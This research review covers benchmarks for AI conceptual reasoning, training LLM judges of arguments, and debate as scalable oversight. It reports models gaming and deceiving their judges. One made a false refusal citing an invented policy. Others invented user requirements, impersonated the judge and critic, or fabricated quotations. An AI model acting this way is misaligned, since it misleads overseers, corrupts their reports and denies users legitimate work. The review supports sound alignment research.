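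The scored questions have an answer key, so they are not conceptual by the definition used here. They test whether a model can work accurately with difficult concepts, which is useful for conceptual reasoning but differs from weighing one theory against another.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) is a weighted average of the three benchmarks, with weights of 60 per cent for LMCA, 20 per cent for ACCoRD and 20 per cent for DTBench. Scores on each run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for a perfect score. The ceiling is 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two, so the index has a ceiling of 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

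As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. Cooper and colleagues post new scores on the index's website as developers release models, so that record may not last long. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 and show no sign of levelling off. If the trend continues, Cooper and colleagues loosely expect the best models to approach the LMCA ceiling around August 2027. They are very unsure when models will approach the ceiling on ACCoRD.

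Models with very different abilities can get the same index score. A model with 70 on LMCA, 65 on ACCoRD and 93 on DTBench would score 73.6, and so would one with 60, 90 and 98. The second model would be more consistent and better at decision theory, but worse at judging arguments. Two-fifths of the index depends on answers that a program can check, so training on consistency and decision problems could raise a model's score without making it a better judge of arguments.

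It is also unclear how far the index measures a distinct skill, since models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it compared. Consistency may partly reflect general ability too. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compared 20 models and found that the more capable ones had fewer circular preferences on one set of questions. On another set, the link was weak once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured options because of their position in the list.

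Still, the CRI ranks some models differently from other benchmarks. Claude Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' models on many outside benchmarks, but none of them does on the CRI. Fable 5 refused some questions, and Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers for those. This is unlikely to explain Fable 5's lower score, since Opus 5 scored highest of all the models. These differences suggest that general ability doesn't fully determine a model's CRI score, although small gaps between models could also be due to chance.

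A model that judges arguments better because it is generally more capable still judges them better, so a shared cause is not a problem for someone who wants to know whether models are improving at conceptual reasoning. It matters more to a developer who trains for this skill in particular, because a rise of a few points on the CRI could come from that training or from a general improvement. The developer would need a comparison model without that training to tell the difference.

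### Recognising style instead of quality

A model could score well on LMCA partly by recognising who wrote a critique. In the 2025 version, model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, while the researchers' own long critiques, written in a distinctive style, were almost always strong. A judge that knew no philosophy could exploit this by rating long critiques in that style highly and anything that sounded like a chatbot poorly. Cooper and colleagues suspect that this kind of meaningless success isn't very difficult.

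The ratings may have a related bias. The rating software hides the source of a critique, but the experts could often tell when a language model had written it. If they expected such critiques to be poor, they may have read them less charitably, and a judge with the same prejudice would score better because of it.

To make fluency a less reliable shortcut for judging arguments, the researchers had models write many critiques and had their best model judges rate them. They then picked some critiques on which the judges disagreed and some that the judges rated highly, including a few that didn't deserve it. But deliberately looking for the judges' mistakes puts those models at a disadvantage, which could distort comparisons between models.

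A stricter test would calculate the score separately for critiques written by models and by people, or have someone rewrite every critique in the same style while preserving the argument. If a judge's score fell sharply, the judge had been relying heavily on style. Cooper and colleagues report neither test. Style probably doesn't explain the whole ranking, since both strong and weak judges could use it, but it makes any particular score harder to interpret, especially for a model trained on the dataset.

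The choice of topics also limits what the scores measure. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, announcing an early release, describes only a small minority of the items as about AI safety or decision theory, and promises more. A model's overall score on that release would therefore have depended mostly on other subjects.

### Judging arguments and producing them

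The index covers only how well models judge arguments. Someone who hires a philosopher, or uses a model as one, also wants new arguments.

LMCA can also test how well models write arguments. Suppose a position has three critiques that experts have rated. One model writes a fourth, and another model rates it after reading the rubric and the three rated examples. Cooper and colleagues report that these ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add such a measure to the index. The size of the rating matters here as well as the order, because a judge that gave every new critique 0.9 would give weak authors the same high score as strong ones.

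This method works best if the author and the judge make different mistakes. Reading the rated examples helps the judge apply the experts' standards, but may not help it catch a flaw that none of the examples contains. The author may also keep producing the kinds of argument that the judge overrates, particularly if training rewards this.

Another approach is to check whether a model applies the same standards when it writes arguments as when it evaluates them. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) defines a measure of how often a model uses a concept the same way in both roles. A low score would reveal a model that recognises a fallacy in other people's arguments but commits it in its own. But a high score would not show that the model's standards are good, because a model that misunderstood the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs in the same way both times would write the faulty critique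 and then approve it.

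## Training a judge of arguments, and training models against it

A model that graded arguments the way experts do could supply the reward that conceptual questions lack. A developer would first have to build this judge, then train another model to write arguments the judge rates highly. Researchers have built a promising judge from a small amount of expert data. The second step has mostly been tried on other open-ended tasks, where models have often learned to exploit the judge.

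### A judge built from a few hundred ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an openly available model. LMCA consists mainly of numerical ratings with few comments, so the model could not learn by imitating the experts' reasoning. Instead, it rated each critique immediately with a single digit from 0 to 9.

Before a language model writes a digit, it assigns a probability to each one, and the researchers calculated the rating from these probabilities. If the model puts 60 per cent on 7, 30 per cent on 8 and 10 per cent on 3, its rating is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 6.9. The rating is the same every time, so there is no need to average several attempts.

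Training the model only to get the average right would have a flaw. It could produce a rating of 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9, even though the expert thought the critique was mediocre. The researchers therefore set a target for all ten digits, using a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve centred on the expert's rating:

q(d) ∝ exp(−(d − e)² / 2σ²)

Here d is a digit, e is the expert's rating on the same scale, and σ is the width of the curve. Training then minimises the cross-entropy between this target and the model's own probabilities p(d):

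loss = −Σ q(d) log p(d)

With an expert rating of 6 and a width of 1, the target puts about 40 per cent of the probability on 6, 24 per cent each on 5 and 7, and 5 per cent each on 4 and 8. This penalises the model less for predictions closer to the expert's rating, which makes sense because the experts' ratings are uncertain.

The researchers split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and made three passes through each training set. The ranking error on unseen critiques fell in all five splits. Training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained judge often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models had the advantage of reasoning in writing and averaging three attempts.

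On one split, the researchers also tried twelve passes through the data.

| Training | Error on English critiques | Error on Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| Three passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| Twelve passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

The longer training used 262 critiques instead of 343 because the researchers held some back to monitor progress. By the end, the model reproduced its training ratings almost perfectly, which can indicate memorisation, but its error on new critiques had also halved. Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 in a separate small test, so the trained Qwen may be close to it. However, one data split is not enough to be sure, and the judge may have learned some of the main rater's quirks along with her standards.

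### What the judge learned

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the human expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original Qwen overrated many of them, especially those by other language models.

| Author of the weak critique | Number | Original model's average rating | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
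| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good reasoning. If so, training might only have taught it to distrust prose that sounds like a chatbot's. The dataset could also explain part of the difference, because its selection process favoured model-written critiques that judges were likely to overrate.

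To find out whether the judge depended on style, the researchers tested it on rewritten critiques and Mandarin translations. The trained model still beat the original on the rewritten critiques, so it had not simply memorised phrases from the training data. On the Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original on two of the five splits after three training passes. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early, but they tried longer training on only one split, which was not one of those two, so it is unknown whether more training would have helped there.

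These tests leave other shortcuts open. A critique that raises six objections, or appeals to the opinion of most philosophers, still does so after translation, and a judge could mark it down for that without following its argument. This might work well on the test set, because such critiques are often weak, but a model trained against the judge could learn to avoid these habits and still argue badly. The judge could also still rely on fluency if the rewritten critiques were as fluent as the originals.

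Stable ratings are also weak evidence of good judgement. Before training, Qwen already gave rewritten critiques almost the same ratings as the originals, yet it rated nearly a third of the weak model-written critiques 0.9 or higher.

### From grading to training

In training, the judge takes the place of the reward model. Many recent experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which has the model write a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's grade with the rest:

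advantage = (grade − group average) / group standard deviation

If four answers get scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. The model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

If all four answers get the same grade, the model learns nothing from them. A useful judge must therefore tell apart answers that one model writes to the same prompt, which are often much more alike than the critiques in a test set. *EvoRS* (2026), which proposes reward systems that change as the model learns, concludes from earlier work that researchers must check a judge on answers produced during training as well as on a fixed collection.

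The judge can give one overall grade or follow a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric for each question from a reference answer. Its criteria fall into four categories: essential points that an answer can't do without, important reasoning, optional extras, and pitfalls. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives a common formula for turning such a list into a reward:

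reward = (total weight of the criteria that the answer meets) / (total of the positive weights)

For the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, a rubric might give 5 points for locating the hidden "ought" in the second premise, 3 for explaining how it gets there, and −2 for saying the first premise is at fault. The sound critique would score 8/8, or 1, and the faulty one −2/8, or −0.25.

The rubric separates them because its author already knew where the mistake was. A new philosophical argument may have no reference answer. A rubric could still contain general criteria, such as whether a critique addresses a central claim, but the judge would then have the difficult task of deciding whether the critique meets them.

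### Exploiting the judge and the rubric

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random error

The bias includes any preference for long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to be correct. In these terms, reward hacking means that training raises the bias instead of the quality. Researchers can't observe true quality directly, so they usually compare the training judge with a stronger one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce this kind of hacking, tracks changes in the difference between the two judges' scores. If the training judge always scores answers 0.1 too high, the difference stays at 0.1. If the difference grows, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge's bias.

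*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows this happening. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

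With the weak judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false, according to the panel. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science.

The judges made similar kinds of mistakes, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or discussed the right topic without making the required claim. All three mistakes would matter in philosophy. For example, if a criterion asks for the strongest objection and an explanation of why the usual reply fails, a careless judge might accept an answer that only states the objection.

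Even accurate grading didn't solve the problem. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without it. On a scale of 1 to 7, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

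The rubrics are the likely cause. About 90 per cent of their weight rewarded including something, and less than 9 per cent rewarded avoiding errors and other faults. It is easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. This link is only a correlation, since the researchers did not change the rubrics to see whether the effect would disappear.

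A judge trained on LMCA's overall ratings may be less vulnerable to this problem, because the experts rate each critique as a whole rather than against a checklist, and they mark it down for errors and padding. The model could still exploit the judge's mistakes in predicting these ratings.

The same researchers found a way to detect stalled progress without a panel. They had the trained model write answers while it could see the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities should get closer if training is working. In all four main runs, this measure was at its best within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score. The weak judge's scores did not reveal the stall, because they kept rising or stayed near their maximum until the end.

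### Judges that reason

A judge that reasons before grading might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this on general requests. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the "gold-standard" judge, whose scores from 0 to 9 defined quality in the experiment.

The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 answers, and smaller Qwen3 judges learned to predict its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores. Liu and colleagues used these smaller judges to train three small models on new prompts for up to 1,200 steps and had the gold-standard judge score the results.

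Most of the models trained against the judges without reasoning eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge dropped. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and dropped later, but even the judge with 14 billion parameters did not prevent the drop, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Training against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters raised the gold-standard scores too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge as well.

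In one example, a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits that lead to success. The trained Llama model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then wrote a line that appeared to mark the end of its response, and added a note praising the response for refusing correctly. Finally, it made up a policy that banned essays, word counts and personal development plans. The gold-standard judge treated the policy as real and reasoned that the refusal deserved a high score, perhaps 9.

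The model used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples that Liu and colleagues inspected. They had already added instructions against such tricks to the judge's prompt, because they had seen similar behaviour in early experiments. Rewriting the prompt to target this trick did not work either.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. On the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with a baseline's. Liu and colleagues submitted the Llama model described above and a second model, which was trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers.

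| Model | Creative writing score | Hard prompts score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a judge that compared pairs | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a judge that scored single answers | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 72.5% | 47.9% |

The second Llama model used a different version of the strategy. It invented extra requirements, attributed them to the user, and wrote an answer that met them. GPT-4.1 often treated the requirements as genuine and marked the other answer down for ignoring them. The other two small models did not do as well on Arena-Hard after training with the single-answer judges, so the result may depend on the model as well as the judge.

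People did not rate these answers, but a user who asks for a harmless essay clearly doesn't want a refusal. A model trained to argue could use subtler versions of the same tricks, such as claiming to have answered the strongest objection or redefining the question to suit its answer.

### Why agreement with experts isn't enough

Liu and colleagues' results show why it can be a mistake to choose the judge that agrees best with experts on a test set, as a developer normally would. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied here by 100 so that 100 is perfect agreement.

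| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge | Trained models' gold-standard scores by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High |

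The 4-billion-parameter judge in the fourth row had the lowest agreement in the table, but the models trained with it still earned high gold-standard scores. Liu and colleagues conclude that judges need access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning. A less encouraging explanation is that a small judge that imitates a large one also learns its weaknesses. Tricks that fool the small judge would then probably fool the large one too, and the high scores in the last two rows would partly reflect those tricks.

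Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that judges that reasoned before answering were worse at training creative-writing models than judges that answered immediately. Their gold-standard judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to predict which Reddit stories got more votes. On a fixed set of stories, smaller judges agreed with it more often when they reasoned. But in seven of eight comparisons, the gold-standard judge gave higher peak ratings to models trained by judges that answered immediately. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy was a better trainer than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

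The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. In both studies, the more successful judges also resembled the gold-standard judge, which reasoned before answering in Liu and colleagues' experiment and answered immediately in Raychev and colleagues'. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that shared preferences could explain part of their result. When they asked a different model to compare the stories, it preferred those from the answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, too few to show a difference.

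High ratings also hid a lack of variety. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the best-rated version of a model began with the same line. A judge that reads one pair of stories at a time can't detect this repetition. A judge that compares essays this way might likewise reward the same philosophical move in every essay.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also choose the better answer for a bad reason. In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues give the example of a user upset about a presentation that went badly. A judge correctly prefers a kind answer to a clinical one, but gives the kind answer's bulleted list as the reason. A model trained by this judge might learn to write more lists.

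Lai and colleagues compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose verdicts were almost equally accurate on three standard tests. They used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The reward rose in both cases, but the model trained with RRM-32B got much worse on other benchmarks, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving.

The judges' explanations differed more than their verdicts. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each explanation with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a test based on human preferences, 59 per cent of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had explanations that missed the main reason, compared with 40 per cent of Qwen3-14B's.

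Training a judge only to choose the right answer can make it more likely to reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons. On HelpSteer3, this training raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 per cent, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with wrong reasons from 40.0 to 46.9 per cent. The R-Align method rewards the judge only when both the verdict and the reason are right. It raised accuracy to 76.3 per cent and reduced the share with wrong reasons to 29.2 per cent.

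The resulting judge also worked better for training models. Lai and colleagues report an average over eight benchmarks, but the results differ between tests with checkable answers and tests graded by models.

| Judge used to train Qwen3-8B | Average on five checkable tests | Average on three model-graded tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before this training) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, no extra training | 56.0 | 64.4 |
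| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Judging reasons avoided most of the decline on checkable tests, which is good evidence that it produced a less harmful reward. But all the improvement over the original model came from tests graded by models, including Arena-Hard-V2, where Liu and colleagues' deceptive models had scored highly. Lai and colleagues penalised overlong answers, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gains, but other features that model judges reward could have contributed.

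Across the judges, a score that required both the right verdict and the right reason had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained models' average results, compared with only 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. These correlations come from a small number of judges, and the average results include the model-graded tests.

The reference reasons also may not have been the right ones. For two of the three tests, Gemini 3 Pro received the correct verdict and then wrote a justification for it. For the third, HelpSteer3, it combined comments from human raters. When people checked how it matched explanations on 53 examples, they largely agreed with it (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but this didn't test whether the reference reasons were correct.

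Nobody can run this check on the conceptual judge as it stands, because it outputs only a digit, without an explanation. LMCA's separate ratings could partly substitute for the check. Suppose a judge gave the faulty Aunt Dahlia critique a low overall rating because it rated the critique as unclear. Its overall rating would match the experts', but its clarity rating would not, since all three experts considered the critique perfectly clear. Having the judge rate more dimensions would reveal some wrong reasons, but not a misunderstanding of the argument that happened to produce the right ratings.

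### Training against a conceptual judge

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that trained a model against a conceptual judge and found that the model wrote better arguments. Developers may have tried this privately. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls such an experiment a natural next step and predicts that reward hacking will be a major challenge. MATS's description of a research fellowship, *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, lists trying training methods and testing them on conceptual benchmarks among the fellows' possible tasks, but reports no results.

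Two recent papers come close to this idea, but neither tests it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses LMCA to measure how well models judge critiques after training for another purpose, but not as a reward. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), a trained critic of machine-learning ideas rewards another model for proposing better ones. This is closer to rewarding good arguments, but the critic only reduces the number of experiments researchers need, and they can eventually test an idea by running it. They would have no experiment to check the verdicts of a judge of philosophical arguments.

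The conceptual judge's success with weak critiques is encouraging, but nobody had optimised those critiques to fool it. Finding no overrated critiques among 58 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 5 per cent. If the rate were only 1 per cent and a model wrote 40,000 weak arguments during training, about 400 would get top marks, and each time training would make similar arguments more likely. Once the model had stopped writing obviously bad arguments, the judge would also have to rank decent ones against each other, the task its training helped with least.

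Short training might still work. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, even models trained with the judges without reasoning improved somewhat before their quality fell, and the model trained with the weak medical judge kept improving on HealthBench, an outside test, until step 200. A developer could look for the point where quality peaks by having experts rate fresh arguments at intervals. At ten minutes each, rating 100 arguments would take about 17 hours of expert time, which is practical for a few checks but not for every step of training.

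## Training with an opponent who attacks the argument

A judge who misses a flaw when reading alone may still recognise it once someone points it out. Debate training relies on this. One model answers a question, another earns reward for exposing faults in the answer, and a judge decides after reading both. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

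A rater who has time to check only a few of an answer's many claims can easily miss a false one. If an opponent knows which claim is false and points it out, the rater needs to check only that claim. Mistakes are then less likely to go unnoticed, so the model that wrote the answer has more to gain from avoiding them.

The method depends on flaws being easier to demonstrate than to hide. The opponent must be able to find real flaws and explain them to a less capable judge, and the judge must find them more convincing than invented ones. If the opponent could talk the judge out of right and wrong answers equally often, the first model would gain nothing by being right.

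### Persuasion with two sides

A model arguing alone can use confidence, repetition and other tricks to get a false answer accepted. When two equally skilled models argue opposite sides, both can use the same tricks, so the tricks tend to cancel out and the side with better evidence keeps its advantage.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The judges saw each question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds, while a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. For comparison, a lone adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

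| Help the judge received | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| A lone adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and choosing the most convincing. Model judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as lone advisers grew more persuasive. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill.

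Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation checker, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story.

They selected persuasive arguments but didn't train the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model on the same kind of task, rewarding it for convincing a judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo. They had fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts, partly because the original model agreed too readily with lone advisers. After debate training, the judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often. Training a lone adviser made it more convincing but didn't make the judge more accurate.

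After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The adviser quoted less, though this change was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For advisers the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

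However, attacking the other side's argument seems to have contributed little. On average, judges were right 68 per cent of the time with a lone adviser, 75 per cent after reading speeches from two advisers who had never seen each other's arguments, and 77 per cent with a debate. Debates with only one round, which left no room for rebuttal, worked as well as longer ones. Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides, so these results provide little evidence on whether an opponent can demonstrate flaws.

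Evidence from other subjects was weaker. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found that when the models chose which answer to defend, wrong answers convinced judges less often in debates than with a lone adviser. Stronger debaters improved the judges' accuracy only modestly, and according to Arnesen and colleagues, this improvement did not extend beyond reading comprehension.

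### Alice and Bob

Google DeepMind's alignment team later tested a form of debate in which the opponent has no answer of its own to defend. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model called Alice solves a competition mathematics problem and a model called Bob criticises the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice and Bob are the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different instructions. Training updates that model in both roles but leaves the judge unchanged.

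The judge votes eight times on each solution. If six votes favour Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In the baseline there is no Bob, and the judge reads Alice's solution alone. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a third version, which rewarded Alice for matching them.

Without Bob, Alice learned to exploit the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

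In one of Alice's late solutions, the problem is about a boss who puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first in the afternoon. The order would then depend only on which of letters 1 to 7 remain, so she answered 2⁷ = 128.

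But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or the boss may bring it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can take any of k + 1 places in the order or be absent. The correct number is therefore

Σ C(7,k) × (k + 2) = 704

where C(7,k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from seven, and k runs from 0 to 7. Alice's solution included invented remarks from Bob and the judge approving her reasoning, and the real judge accepted it. An opponent could have exposed the mistake in one sentence by pointing out that letter 9 might arrive later.

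Bob did something similar on another problem, which asked for the smallest value of an expression involving three positive numbers. Alice's method needed an equation to have three positive solutions, but she checked only a necessary condition for this and didn't check whether it was sufficient. Bob replied in fewer than 100 words that the equation has only one real solution at her supposed minimum, and the judge ruled against her.

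With Bob present, Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling, and the judge remained much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves right and wrong answers equally often. A judge's accuracy can be misleading, because a judge that approves nearly everything can score high when most answers are right.

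| Training | Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Alice alone | Judge | 72.6% |
| Alice and Bob | Judge | 74.7% |
| Alice alone | Answer key | 77.3% |

Adding Bob raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, about 45 per cent of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues think the steadier accuracy matters more than the higher peak. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps its gains is safer than one that requires stopping at the right moment.

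The comparison combines three runs without Bob and four with him, and only one run used the answer key. The researchers estimate a 99.87 per cent chance that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several answers to the same problem as independent.

In a post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training, the developer uses only Alice's first answer and discards Bob and any later replies, whose purpose is to make the reward more accurate. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney, who makes the best case available whatever the truth. Bob may even lie, as long as this pressure teaches Alice to give better answers.

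### When the opponent fools the judge

Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she must prepare for every possible attack. In early experiments without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The judge favoured long texts, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. The successful runs penalised Bob for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. The penalty stopped him from dominating but may also have kept him from explaining subtle errors.

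Even with the limit, Bob didn't become an honest critic. He learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. In most runs he had instructions to confirm correct solutions. Early in training he often did, but later he rarely conceded, because conceding earned him no reward.

The researchers also tried a weaker judge that could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under fifty words. Bob now made up quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable and brought her accuracy close to that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge, although her replies included accusations and text in all capitals as well as mathematics.

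A separate experiment suggests that the bottleneck is explaining flaws to the judge rather than recognising them. Bob learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the researchers rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions side by side made Alice exploit it faster, and requiring her to write numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy. Using a fixed critic instead of training Bob alongside Alice worked no better than having no critic. A critic that doesn't learn may give Alice another set of weaknesses to exploit.

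Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why debate keeps the judge reliable. They describe a similar experiment by another team on easier mathematics, in which accuracy rose even though the critic increasingly misled the judge. An opponent can therefore improve the answers, at least for a time, without making the debate trustworthy.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate has a more basic problem when the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They found it in debates between people about physics questions, and could construct such arguments for every question they studied.

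A simplified version of their example concerns RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians know that it has smaller factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none and offers two premises:

- RSA-2048 has no factor between 2 and some large number X.
- It has no factor between X and its square root.

Any number that has smaller factors has one no larger than its square root, so at least one premise is false. The honest debater knows that a premise is false but can't say which one without learning something new about the factors. The dishonest debater can then split each premise into claims about smaller ranges, and almost every claim the judge examines will be true.

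In this case the honest debater could explain that factoring is unusually hard, so failing to find the error proves little. Ordinary arguments are harder to defend against because a dishonest debater can add plausible claims that would probably be true if the answer were right, but that each have only an even chance of being true if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and ten such claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is less than 1 in 1,000, yet both debaters may not know which claims are false.

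The opponent could say that a long argument probably contains a mistake, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. If one of 1,000 steps is false and the judge can check only 20 at random, the judge will find the false step 2 per cent of the time.

Barnes and Christiano had already found ways to counter simpler tricks. For example, to stop debaters from changing the meaning of an ambiguous word, they proposed saving a copy of each debater when it makes a claim. The opponent can question this copy, which has not seen the later arguments. This helps against evasion, but not when neither side can locate the flaw in an argument.

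Later proposals redesign the debate so that the honest side needs less computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable number of steps, even against an opponent who uses vastly more. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a model may reach an answer quickly by a method people can't follow, and that the version of the reasoning they could check may be too long to write out.

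*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposes a different task for the opponent. One model, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true and doesn't have to identify the false one. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. A prover that doesn't know where its own argument fails can't reliably correct the estimates, so it gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither model can find.

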